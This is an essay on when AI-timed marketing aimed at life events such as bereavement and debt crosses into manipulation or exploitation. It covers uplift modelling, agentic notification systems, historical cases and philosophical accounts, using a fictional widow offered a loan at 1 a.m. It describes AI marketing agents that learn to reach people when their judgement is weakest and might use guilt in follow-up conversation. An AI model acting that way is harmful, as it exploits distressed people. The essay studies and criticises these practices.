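# When AI-timed personalized outreach crosses from persuasion into manipulation

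## How sellers learn of life events and time their approach

Timed outreach is marketing that reaches a person at a moment the seller has chosen using data about them. The moment often follows a birth, death, divorce, diagnosis, job loss, house move or other life event that changes what people need or how well they can decide. Shops, banks and colleges have worked this way for decades with mailing lists and call centres. AI systems can now do most of this work, inferring the event from ordinary records, picking the hour, writing the message and holding the conversation that follows.

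Some timed outreach is welcome, and a family that has just moved house may be glad to hear from a broadband company. The hard cases are those where the seller says nothing false but still seems to mistreat the customer. Manipulation, roughly, is influence that works by getting around or misusing a person's judgement. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's situation, and it can happen even when that person agrees and gains something. Whether a timed message amounts to either depends largely on what data the seller's system had and what its designers set it to maximise, so the mechanics come first.

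### Collecting signals and inferring the event

*The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) divides personalised marketing into three stages: a company collects data, processes it into a profile, and delivers a message that fits the profile. Companies collect data from their own dealings with customers. A bank sees payments, a retailer sees purchases, and a social network sees posts and when people write them. Companies can also buy data from outside sources. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, the journalist Duhigg (2012) listed what the American retailer Target could buy about a shopper, including job history and whether the person had ever divorced or declared bankruptcy. Target declined to say which of these it bought.

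Payment records alone can reveal life events. In *Leveraging fine-grained transaction data for customer life event predictions*, de Caigny, Coussement and de Bock used a year of records from a large European financial company, about 60 million debit transactions by some 132,000 customers, to predict four events: a move, the birth of a child, a new relationship and the end of one. Someone has to list the events in advance for models of this kind, but newer ones may not need such a list. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system that a major Japanese bank uses for marketing analysis. It uses the name of the other account in a payment and the direction the money moved to produce descriptive tags, including "homeowner adapting to a life-stage change" and "post-retirement asset and inheritance planning". It has no separate model for detecting events.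 A bank with such a system could end up holding a tag that points to a death in the family without anyone having decided to look for one.

Sellers can also learn of life events from conversations with customers. *FinLifeBench* (2026), a test that researchers built with support from the South Korean bank KakaoBank, measures how well an AI system can reconstruct fictional customers' life changes from incidental remarks in banking chats. *FinLifeBench* calls this ability "privacy-sensitive" and says systems should obtain consent before updating anyone's profile.

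Whatever the source, the signal that causes the system to make contact is the trigger.

### Estimating uplift

A seller who knows that a customer has just lost a spouse still doesn't know whether writing to them will be profitable. The older approach was to predict who was likely to buy and contact those people. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) describes two problems with it. Some of the likely buyers would have bought anyway, so the mailing is wasted on them, and a few would have bought if the campaign hadn't annoyed them. The seller's money is better spent on customers who will buy only if contacted.

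Uplift is the change in the chance of a purchase that the contact itself causes:

uplift(x) = P(purchase | contact, x) − P(purchase | no contact, x)

Here x stands for everything the seller knows about the person. Uplift is the chance that someone with these characteristics buys after a contact, minus the chance that they buy without one. Nobody can observe one customer in both conditions, so the seller contacts a random part of a group, leaves the rest alone and compares how often each part buys. *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (2018) describes the simplest method, in which an analyst fits one model to the people who got the message and another to those who did not, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's.

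The two approaches can rank the same customers in opposite order. In an invented example, a regular borrower has a 60% chance of taking a loan without any message and 61% with one, while a customer in sudden difficulty has a 0.5% chance without a message and 5% with one. A model of likely buyers ranks the regular borrower first. An uplift model ranks the customer in difficulty first, because the message raises that customer's chance by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1 for the regular borrower.

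*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists four types of customer that marketers distinguish. "Sure things" buy whether or not the seller contacts them, "lost causes" never buy, "do-not-disturbs" buy unless contacted, and "persuadables" buy only if contacted. Marketers target the persuadables. *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling* (2019) points out that a coupon can raise sales and still lose money, and proposes targeting the customers who bring in the most additional revenue. For a lender, this would favour people who borrow more and pay more for it.

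The formula does not show why the contact changed the outcome. A reminder about a discount and an offer that arrives when the reader is too tired to compare prices can both produce an uplift of 4.5 points. Both readers are "persuadable" in this technical sense. Unless the designers add some way to tell them apart, a system that ranks people by uplift will select those whose judgement is easiest to sway as readily as those who lacked a piece of information.

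### Choosing the hour, the words and the next attempt

The same formula extends to timing if "contact" is replaced with "contact at hour t with message m". The system then searches for the hour and message that give the highest value. The no-contact term is constant for any one person, so the best hour is when that person is most likely to say yes.

Systems that schedule phone notifications make this calculation, though usually for clicks rather than purchases. *TIM* (2024), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, predicts how likely a user is to click in each time slot of the day and spreads a daily quota of notifications over the slots. It maximises p·n − λ‖n‖², where p holds the predicted click rates, n holds the number of notifications per slot, and the λ term is a penalty that keeps the system from crowding them all into the best slot. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation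 System* (2026) describes a system with no fixed timetable. Each time it runs, it decides whether to send a notification now and when to run next.

Agrawal (2026) argues in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* that companies have spent years optimising whom to notify, about what and when, but have neglected the wording. Most still fill names and products into templates. A language model can combine the weather, the hour and the customer's habits in one natural sentence, and it can choose whether to appeal to urgency, value, novelty or what other people are buying. The gains look modest when isolated. At the delivery company DoorDash, messages that fitted the user's context raised engagement by 1.8% over personalised templates, with the recommended item held constant. Agrawal draws an ethical line at invented scarcity and false urgency, which leaves open the case of an accurate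 message about something that really is urgent.

If the recipient replies, the model can continue the conversation by answering questions, responding to objections and asking for a decision. Each reply also reveals more about the person's state while the sale is still in progress.

In the last step, the system learns from how people respond. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes a commercial system in unusual detail, though all three writers work for the company that sells it. Its agents choose the components of a message, when and how often to send it, and the channel (a phone notification, an email or a text). They try combinations, favour those that have done well, and keep experimenting with the rest. They maximise a reward that combines app openings, signs of interest and purchases, with a correction meant to count only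 what the messages caused. The trial covered 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app over eleven months. Human marketers managed the material for the first four months, and the agents worked alone from a fixed library for the remaining seven. In that second phase, clicks on notifications were 57% higher than under the app's usual messaging. Purchases were 0.2% higher, with a margin of error of 0.27, so there may have been no effect on sales. The trial also did not single out people in distress, so whether people under stress are easier to sell to needs separate evidence.

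### Life-event marketing before AI agents

The idea that life events make people more open to sellers goes back at least to the 1984 work of Alan Andreasen, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. As Duhigg recounts it, Andreasen's team found that shoppers bought products like soap and toothpaste out of habit, and promotions rarely changed what they bought. Major life changes loosened these habits. Newlyweds were more likely to switch coffee, people in a new house to switch cereal, and divorcing people to switch beer. Andreasen wrote that customers at such moments are "vulnerable to intervention by marketers", though this vulnerability does them little harm when the product is coffee. Later work on British households by Trinh, Wright and Stern is loosely consistent with his findings. Across 45 brands, loyalty fell as young single people became couples and then families,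 and rose again in later life. But the study compared stages of life, not the weeks after an event.

According to Duhigg, Target's marketers asked the company's statistician Andrew Pole in 2002 whether he could identify pregnant customers even if they did not want the store to know. Birth records are usually public, so competitors all write to new parents at once, and Target wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester. Pole found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together yielded a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. After some women reacted badly to the resulting advertisements, the company placed lawn mowers next to the nappies so that the selection looked random. "As long as we don't spook her, it works," one executive told Duhigg. The offers may have been useful, since expectant mothers need nappies, but by the executive's description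 the campaign depended on the women not knowing why they received them. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccurate information and declined to say which. Its revenue rose from $44 billion to $67 billion between 2002 and 2010, but it published no separate figures showing how much the score contributed.

A much harsher example comes from American for-profit colleges. In its 2012 report on the industry, the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee reproduced a page from a 2007 manual that the Vatterott chain used to train recruiters. The groups to enrol included "Recent Divorce", "Low Self-Esteem" and "Experienced a Recent Death". Its stated reason was that "Pain is the greater motivator in the short term." The committee's company profile, *Vatterott Education Holdings, Inc*, reports that the college advised recruiters to ring anyone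 who had enquired online every day for at least a month. It also reports that one diploma in information security cost $24,500, against $4,383 for a similar course at the local community college, and that 26.6% of the students who began repaying loans in 2008 defaulted within three years. Those figures cover all Vatterott students, and nobody has calculated them separately for the bereaved.

The committee also found scripts for the conversation itself. At ITT, another chain, a "pain funnel" gave recruiters increasingly hurtful questions to ask, ending with whether the prospect had given up trying to deal with the problem. ITT's lawyers said the company had not sanctioned it, but the recruiter who adapted it said she had trained staff across Southern California to use it. WGBH's *What Former Employees Say ITT Tech Did to Scam Its Students* (2016) describes firms that helped colleges find such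 prospects by combining public records, credit card information and social media profiles to model which people a college should call.

Other sellers considered the time and date. PHD's *New Beauty Study Reveals Days, Times And Occasions When U.S. Women Feel* (2013), a press release from a media agency, reported a survey of 648 women, 46% of whom felt least attractive on Mondays. PHD advised beauty brands to concentrate their advertising in "prime vulnerability moments" and to offer encouragement and quick fixes. PHD asked women how they felt but did not measure whether they bought more. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Truthdig's *Advertising Deplorably Targets Women at Their Worst*, observed that sellers can only reach people at their lowest if they can reach them at almost any time, which phones had made possible.

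In 2017 the newspaper The Australian obtained an internal document from Facebook's Sydney office. According to The Independent, it described how the company could tell from posts when users as young as 14 felt "defeated", "overwhelmed" or "stressed". A spokeswoman cited in RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) denied that advertisers received such information and said the document had not followed the company's research process. The leak is evidence that people at Facebook described the capability, but not that any advertiser used it. The trade in ready-made labels is broader. Companies sort consumers under thousands of keywords, including "eating disorder" and "fragile senior", according to the European consumer organisation BEUC's March 2026 checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*.

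### What companies run in 2025 and 2026

Banks are the sellers best placed to notice a death or a missed bill, and some advertise that they predict life events. *Davivienda* (Halim, 2025), a success story written for the software company Dataiku, describes a bank with 21 million customers that forecasts family planning, property purchases and health-related events to time its offers. A vendor's account is weak evidence of how well this works. *Identifying actionable customer behavior through advanced analysis of bank transaction data* reports that few banks have gone beyond basic use of what account data reveal about life events.

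Chatbots give sellers new ways to learn about people and contact them. In 2025 Meta confirmed that it was testing bots that send unprompted follow-up messages to people who had recently chatted with them. Since 16 December 2025 it has also used conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most countries. It said it would leave out topics such as health, religion and politics, but its examples did not mention bereavement or debt. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest plans, and promised to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Salesforce and other software companies sell AI agents that write to prospective customers, answer their questions and book sales meetings, mostly for businesses that sell to other businesses. None of these companies describes its product as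 a way to find the bereaved or the indebted, but together the products cover every step from learning of a life event to contacting the person.

### Maria and the loan at 1 a.m.

The following case and its numbers are fictional. The case combines the steps into one example that readers can use to test a definition or a legal rule.

Maria's husband died three weeks ago, and she is behind on her bills. Her lender's AI agent detects a payment to a funeral director, the end of her husband's wages, and two failed direct debits. It infers a recent death and a shortage of money. At 1 a.m. it sends Maria an offer of a costly loan and can answer her questions. Every statement in the message, including the price, is true.

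| What the lender does (invented figures) | Share of people like Maria who borrow | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 0.5% | – |
| Sends the offer at noon | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Sends the offer at 1 a.m. | 5% | 4.5 points |

Among a thousand people in Maria's position, 5 borrow if the lender sends no message, 20 if it sends one at noon and 50 if it sends one at 1 a.m. If the message puts nobody off borrowing, 45 of those 50 would not have taken the loan without it. And if everyone who would borrow after a noon message would also borrow after a 1 a.m. message, 30 of the 50 would not have borrowed if the message had come at noon. We can't tell from these figures why the timing mattered. Those 30 people may have been too exhausted to think about the interest, or 1 a.m. may have been their first quiet moment to deal with money.

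Three variants each change one feature of the case.

- **The noon mailing.** The lender sends the same offer, word for word, to all its customers at noon. Maria receives it because everybody does, and no inference about her plays any part.
- **The pension message.** The agent makes the same inference from the same payments, but the message tells Maria that she has a right to a survivor's pension and explains how to claim it. Her bereavement is the trigger here too, and the uplift in claims might well be larger than the uplift in loans.
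- **The unexplained hour.** The lender's staff have told the system only to increase the number of completed loans. It has tried many hours and settled on 1 a.m. for customers whose records resemble Maria's. No field in the database reads "bereaved", and nobody at the lender knows why the hour works. Maria gets the same message with the same effect.

A company could plausibly send a message at an hour it can't explain. The agents that Jeunen and colleagues describe learn sending times from results. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde observe that automated testing lets companies find the most persuasive technique for each consumer without knowing what the individual changes do.

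The rules that bind Maria's lender depend on where she lives. In the European Union, the main one is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which bans misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices towards consumers and applies even to a message written for a single person. The United Kingdom bans unfair commercial practices under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lenders and other financial companies, and can act against abusive practices as well as unfair or deceptive ones.

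## What separates persuasion from manipulation and exploitation

Maria's lender told her nothing false and made no threats, but it may still have manipulated her, exploited her, or both. Philosophers still disagree about how to define either word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough groups and adds several that fit none of them. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, also defends his own definition, so he has a stake in his objections to the others.

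### Telling the notions apart

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" to mean giving someone reasons, either arguments or incentives, that they can reflect on and evaluate. People sometimes use the word more broadly, for any way of changing a mind. A car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late might point out that customers shop later on summer evenings, or she might offer overtime pay. Either way, the staff know what she wants and can refuse. Maria's lender would be persuading her if it set out the terms of a loan and she borrowed because they suited her.

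Coercion removes every acceptable alternative. The dealer coerces her staff if she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, and the lender would coerce Maria if it threatened to call in her existing debts unless she took on a new one. People under coercion still understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in.

Deception means causing someone to believe something false, such as a wrong interest rate. Susser and his co-authors treat nearly all deception as manipulation, and so does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. But manipulators can also use true statements. Someone can win an argument with a partner by bringing up something true but unrelated that the partner still feels guilty about.

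Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation are ways of changing a decision, whereas exploitation concerns what one side gains from the other's situation. Many people would say that a tow-truck driver exploits a motorist stranded in a snowstorm by charging ten times the usual rate, even if the driver tells no lies and offers something the motorist badly wants.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines the person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting choice goes against the person's interests. If the lender manipulated Maria and the loan happened to save her home, she suffered process harm but not outcome harm.

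### Rival accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a person's decision in a way that they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People who notice that somebody is trying to sway them can take that into account, put up defences and reach a decision that is still their own. In one example, friends parade martinis in front of a man who loves them but shouldn't drink. He gives in, but he knows what his friends are doing, so they have tempted him without manipulating him. In another, his friends know that he worries about his weight and post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He stays sober and never suspects a plan, so they have manipulated him even though he made the better choice.

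The only condition Susser and his co-authors set for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. Manipulators usually target a particular person and exploit a weakness, which makes the practice more worrying. They judge the conduct described in the leaked Facebook document "manipulative beyond any doubt", if it happened, because few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. They also discuss a case close to Maria's. Uber used to urge drivers who were logging off to keep driving until they had earned some arbitrary sum. Susser and his co-authors don't count this as manipulation because the drivers could see what Uber was doing, but they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to when drivers' bills were due.

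Uplift, which counts only the sales that contact causes, can also miss manipulation as they define it. They hold that a person can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway, because the wrong lies in the interference, not the result. Of the 50 people in a thousand who borrow after the 1 a.m. message, five would have borrowed without it. Uplift excludes those five, but hidden influence may have affected them too.

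The usual objection is that much manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the victim of a guilt trip often knows what is happening. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who can't resist such tactics has been coerced, and someone who could resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons. This answer makes a good deal of behaviour that most people resent sound blameless. It would also let a company avoid the charge of manipulation by being open about what it was doing.

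Noggle first explained manipulation as a form of trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) held that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulators try to make them fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. In Maria's case, attention probably falls short. At 1 a.m. she may be so relieved to be able to pay tomorrow's bills that she barely considers the interest rate, even though she has read it. The philosopher Michael Cholbi adds that a worn-down person may form an intention that doesn't reflect their considered values.

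Some manipulation, such as nagging and emotional blackmail, works by pressure rather than trickery. The manipulator makes refusal unpleasant, but not enough to count as coercion, as when a doctor shows that she will be upset if the patient turns down a drug. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tried to explain both pressure and trickery with one theory. He argued that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement, which is itself a kind of mistake. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake in what they think or do.

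So the same tactic can be manipulative with one person and harmless with another. Noggle (2026), in *Reflections on Cohen on Manipulation*, calls this the "Dual Use Phenomenon". Lowering someone's confidence manipulates a person who was judging well but corrects one who was overconfident. Engineers painted lines across Chicago's Lake Shore Drive that get closer together before a curve, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and brake. Noggle accepts the surprising result that this is manipulation, though justified, because it works through a false impression. His account is the hardest to apply from outside, because the lender or a court would have to know how Maria weighed the loan, and payment records don't show that.

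The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise "nudges", argued in his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence* that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He did not require the influence to be hidden, because nobody can say how much a person must know for it to count as open. For example, it is unclear whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly who wants to influence them and how, but that the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings.

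They also object that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition requires a value judgement. He allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnap victim. But if tricking the kidnapper is justified, then presumably it engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it needed to, so it wasn't manipulation. By his 2025 book, Sunstein doubted that any precise definition could capture the everyday idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. This seems sensible for consumer protection, which doesn't need a definition that also covers everyday behaviour such as flirting.

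Michael Klenk, a philosopher who works on digital technology, judges manipulation by the influencer's attitude. On his view, people manipulate when they use a method without caring whether it reveals any reason to do what the influencer wants. The selling systems described earlier come very close to this, because the formula for uplift has no term for whether the customer understood the offer. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one", and the same is true of a system that scores messages by sales alone. Klenk's account may cover too much, though, since the writer of an advertising jingle doesn't much care about reasons either.

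Shlomo Cohen abandons strict definitions and argues that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The 1 a.m. loan has most of these features. Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, since ordinary tact often depends on it. Noggle answers that "Jones influenced me" is a report, while "Jones manipulated me" is usually a complaint, and that people need a word for the complaint.

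### Manipulation as a feature of markets

Philosophers mostly write about one person manipulating another, but the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued in 1999 that whole markets also tend toward manipulation. By "market manipulation" they meant sellers' exploitation of cognitive biases to influence what consumers buy. They thought competition would drive it, since a firm that doesn't exploit a profitable bias loses sales to one that does, whether or not anyone at either firm understands the bias.

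Hanson and Kysar had in mind biases that most people share. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Ryan Calo argued that personal data let companies "surface the specific ways each individual consumer deviates from rational decision-making" (quoted in Strycharz and Duivenvoorde). He described companies nudging people to reveal more than they meant to, then using that information to design better nudges. He also described companies running online experiments to decide how to present each advertisement. He wrote that companies would be able to make people easy to exploit, rather than waiting for such people to come along.

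For Calo, the warning sign is the use of such techniques by a seller whose interests diverge from the customer's. The lender earns more when Maria pays more, but gains nothing at her expense by telling her about a pension. Susser and colleagues think this misses the deeper harm, which is to autonomy and can occur even when both sides want the same thing. Still, a regulator can check whether a seller gains at the customer's expense much more easily than whether the customer chose autonomously.

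### Exploitation that leaves the victim better off

Alan Wertheimer's 1996 book *Exploitation* is the main source of the idea that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and gain from it. Wertheimer judged whether one side had taken unfair advantage by comparing the price with what buyers and sellers would settle on in a competitive market where neither could take special advantage of the other's situation. On this test, the tow-truck driver's price is unfair because several drivers bidding for the job would have charged far less.

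On this test, Maria's loan could be costly without exploiting her. Lending to someone who is behind on her bills is risky, so a lender in a competitive market would charge her more than it charges others. The loan exploits her only if its price is higher than that competitive price, or if other terms are unfair. The same loan at the same price is equally fair whether the message offering it arrives at noon or at 1 a.m.

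Wertheimer took seriously the puzzle of how it can be wrong to help someone a little when it would have been permissible not to help them at all. If the driver had no duty to stop, then stopping and charging ten times the usual rate still leaves the motorist better off than if he had driven past. Matt Zwolinski has used this reasoning to defend high prices after disasters, since the seller at least offers something that people need. Ruth Sample argues in her 2003 book *Exploitation* that we exploit people when we use them for our own advantage in a way that fails to respect them, for example by disregarding what they need to live decently. Charging the market price doesn't rule this out, because desperate people may have helped to set it.

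The puzzle has less force against timed outreach because Maria's lender could move its 1 a.m. offer to noon rather than withdraw it. She would lose nothing by the change except, perhaps, a quiet moment to read the offer. In the invented figures, 30 of the 50 people who borrow at night would have turned down the same loan at noon. If the loan is bad for them, they gained nothing from being offered it at night, so the lender has Zwolinski's defence only if the loan is good for them.

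### An argument against timed outreach

The case against messages like Maria's usually runs through four premises:

1. The seller chose the moment because the customer's resistance was low.
2. Influence that depends on low resistance does not work by giving reasons.
3. Such influence is manipulative.
4. Profiting from it is exploitative.

The lender has to pick some hour, but its reason for picking this one is still open to criticism. Sellers will say in reply to premise 1 that all advertising is timed, since shops sell umbrellas when it rains and every message has to arrive at some hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. Because he is bound to bump into other passengers, he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't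 excuse what he did to his rival.

A better reply is that need also peaks at such moments. A widow who is behind on her bills needs money more than most people do, and a seller who avoided everyone in distress would leave some of them without help. Maria's case is a partial answer to this, because her debts are the same at noon and at 1 a.m., so her need for money can't explain why the share of borrowers rises from 2% to 5%. The two hours differ in whether people have time to read the message and in how tired or frightened they are. A lender could find out which matters by asking borrowers, before they sign, how much they will repay in total. If the night-time borrowers get it right as often as the noon borrowers, the increase seems to come from having time to read. If they do much worse, some of the extra loans probably come from impaired judgement.

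The variant in which nobody knows why the hour works poses a different problem, because no person chose it for the customer's low resistance. Susser and his co-authors require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, which seems to excuse the lender, but they also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A lender has arguably adopted such a strategy if it gives a system the records of bereaved customers, lets it search for the most profitable hour and tells it only to complete more loans. Marcia Baron, writing about manipulation between people, thinks that wanting one's way and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists some philosophers' proposal that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Whether one uses the looser sense or the stricter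 one, premise 1 has to cover recklessness, or it will excuse the sellers who took the least care to find out what their systems were doing.

Premise 2 is too strong. True information, such as the interest rate in Maria's message, gives a reason at any hour. The premise also assumes that an influence works through either reasons or weakness, when it can work through both. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, questions the dominant view that manipulators must bypass or subvert reason. Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that manipulators exploit people's efforts to respond to reasons. Maria may reason carefully from the true statement that the money will arrive by morning and still give too little thought to the following year.

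So the premise needs to be about the difference the timing makes. The message gives Maria reasons whenever it arrives. If it succeeds more often at night because she is less able to weigh those reasons, they don't explain the added success. This version of the premise can still hold when the message's information is true, but it depends on evidence about how well tired and grieving people weigh reasons.

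Premise 3 is also too broad, because plenty of influence works without giving reasons and isn't manipulative. People dress up for job interviews, and graphic pictures of diseased lungs can discourage people from smoking even if they learn nothing new from them. To count as manipulation, influence has to make the person's decision worse in some way, and accounts of manipulation differ on how.

The accounts disagree most sharply about timing that the seller openly admits. Suppose the message told Maria that the lender was writing at 1 a.m. because recently bereaved customers are more likely to accept at that hour. On the hidden-influence account, this is no longer manipulation. Susser and colleagues conclude that even an employee who openly tries to make a coworker, a recovering alcoholic, relapse in order to beat him to a promotion is not manipulating him. On Noggle's account, the message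 can still be manipulative if Maria borrows against her better judgement. On Klenk's, it can still be manipulative because the lender doesn't care whether she has good reason to borrow. Most people would probably side with Noggle and Klenk, since admitting to a scheme doesn't make it decent. But the open message would surely sell fewer loans, which suggests that concealment was part of the reason the original worked.

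Premise 4 treats manipulation and exploitation as one charge, but either can occur without the other. By Wertheimer's test, profit from manipulation is exploitative only if the terms are unfair, so someone who tricks a friend into buying a good car at a fair price has manipulated the friend without exploiting them. The tow-truck driver, by contrast, exploits a customer but doesn't manipulate them. On Sample's view the two are much more closely connected, because playing on someone's grief to sell them a loan is itself a way of failing to respect them.

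A narrower argument still holds. A seller manipulates a customer when it picks a moment when the customer is less able to weigh the offer, knows this or doesn't care, and makes extra sales as a result. It also exploits the customer if the terms are unfair or if it disregards the customer's needs. Courts judge the misuse of a stronger position by different criteria, under the doctrine of undue influence.

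### Maria and the variants under each account

The table assumes that Maria's message does not explain why it arrived when it did.

| Account | Loan at 1 a.m. | Noon mailing | Pension message | Unexplained hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | No | Probably not, since the subject shows why she got it | Disputed, because nobody intended it |
| Trickery or mistake | Manipulative if it leads her to misjudge the loan | No, unless the text causes a mistake | No, it corrects a gap in her knowledge | Same as at 1 a.m., unless manipulation has to be an attempt |
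| Pressure | Not yet, since refusing costs her nothing | No | No | Not yet |
| Too little reflection | Probably manipulative | No | No | Probably manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative | Possibly | No, if the lender wants to inform her | Manipulative |
| Exploitation as unfair terms | Only if the terms are unfair | Only if the terms are unfair | No | Only if the terms are unfair |
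| Exploitation as lack of respect | Exploitative | Less clearly | No | Probably exploitative |

Under all or nearly all of these accounts, the pension message is neither manipulative nor exploitative. It relies on the same inference about the same death that the lender uses, so under them a company doesn't manipulate or exploit someone merely by acting on a bereavement. Doing so might breach privacy law, but that is a separate issue.

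They differ slightly on the noon mailing. On Klenk's view, a bulk advertiser who cares only about sales is also careless about reasons, so Klenk may have to accept that much ordinary advertising is mildly manipulative. Critics of advertising since the economist John Kenneth Galbraith have said roughly the same. Others, such as the philosopher Robert Arrington, reply that advertisements very rarely manipulate anyone.

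The accounts differ most clearly on the unexplained hour. A sale that feels to Maria exactly like the original is hard to condemn under accounts that require an intention or an attempt to cause a mistake, but easy to condemn under those that consider her reflection or the lender's carelessness. As more sellers let software choose the timing, accounts that require someone to have planned the manipulation will apply to fewer cases.

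The entry in the table's pressure row could change within minutes. Maria can ignore the first message without consequence, but the lender's agent can also hold a conversation. If she hesitates and it suggests that she is letting her family down, it has begun to use guilt to make refusing harder. The table covers the opening message, so a seller could pass on that message and fail three replies later.

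### Need, disclosure and later endorsement

Anne Barnhill has suggested that in practical ethics, identifying the feature that prompted a complaint often matters more than agreeing on a definition. Three questions recur in the disputes over Maria, and a seller could try to answer each with evidence.

**Did the seller choose the moment for need or for weakness?** A message about survivors' pensions is useful after a death because that is when the right to one arises. No similar need explains the rise in loans between noon and 1 a.m. The question is harder to answer when need and weakness coincide, as they do after most bereavements. The seller then has to compare several moments within the same period of need, which it can't do if it has only ever tried 1 a.m. or if it records sales without checking what its customers understood.

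One test for manipulation is whether a message would still work if it truthfully said why it came now. Target's campaign for pregnant women fails this test by its own executive's account, since it worked as long as the company did not "spook" them. But a drop in response doesn't prove manipulation, because a customer might recoil from a helpful message on learning that her bank had noticed a payment to a funeral director. A sentence in a privacy policy that nobody reads would not count as disclosure, because the customer still wouldn't know why the message had come. And a message that passes the test could still be manipulative, if Noggle and Klenk are right that people can manipulate in the open.

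**Would the buyer endorse the purchase later?** Susser and his co-authors describe autonomous choices as ones that people can endorse for their own reasons. A lender could ask Maria some weeks later, when she is rested and knows how the message was timed, whether she would make the same decision again. Her answer wouldn't be conclusive, because people defend purchases they have already made and regret sound decisions that turn out badly. The man whose friends planted the articles about alcohol might be glad he stayed sober and still object to how they managed it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote that he wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. Maria should therefore have the chance to say what she thinks of both the loan and how the lender approached her.

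Asking buyers later whether they endorse their purchase also helps answer the writer Sarah Skwire, who has complained that experts call a sale manipulative when ordinary people buy things the experts think foolish. A rule that treated every widow as incapable of borrowing sensibly would deserve that complaint. Asking the customer leaves more of the judgement to her, but she answers after she has signed, so the lender can use her answer to change how it treats the next customer but not to protect Maria.

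## Whether people under stress are easier to sell to

The case against Maria's lender depends on the assumption that grief, debt and the late hour make her easier to sell to. That assumption combines three claims that each need their own evidence: stress changes people's decisions, marketing sways people under stress more than it sways others, and sellers earn more by choosing stressful moments.

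It is possible for stress to change decisions without making marketing any more effective. Suppose that 1% of calm customers and 5% of anxious ones take out a loan without any prompting, and that a message adds one percentage point in both groups. Anxious people are then far more likely to borrow, but the message has the same uplift in each group. Marketing works better on people under stress only if

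uplift(stressed) > uplift(calm)

Even then, a seller profits from the timing only if the extra sales are worth more than the defaults, refunds and complaints they bring.

### How stress, sadness and lack of money change decisions

In the best-known experiment on sadness and spending, published in 2008, Cynthia Cryder and colleagues showed 33 people either a sad film clip about a death or a neutral one about nature, then asked what they would pay for an insulated water bottle. The sad group offered $2.11 on average and the neutral group $0.56. The experiment suggests that sadness makes people willing to pay more, but with only about 16 people in each group, it is too small to show reliably by how much. The result also may not apply to decisions as large as taking out a loan.

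In 2013, Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber studied sadness and impatience, which is closer to Maria's situation. In three experiments, they offered people a choice between some money now and more money in three months. The typical sad participant would accept 13% to 34% less than the typical neutral one to avoid the wait. Disgust did not have the same effect, so the cause seems to be sadness in particular rather than bad feelings in general. Taking a costly loan also means getting money now and giving up more later. But the sadness in these studies came from a film clip and probably faded within the hour, and nobody knows whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears over weeks of grief.

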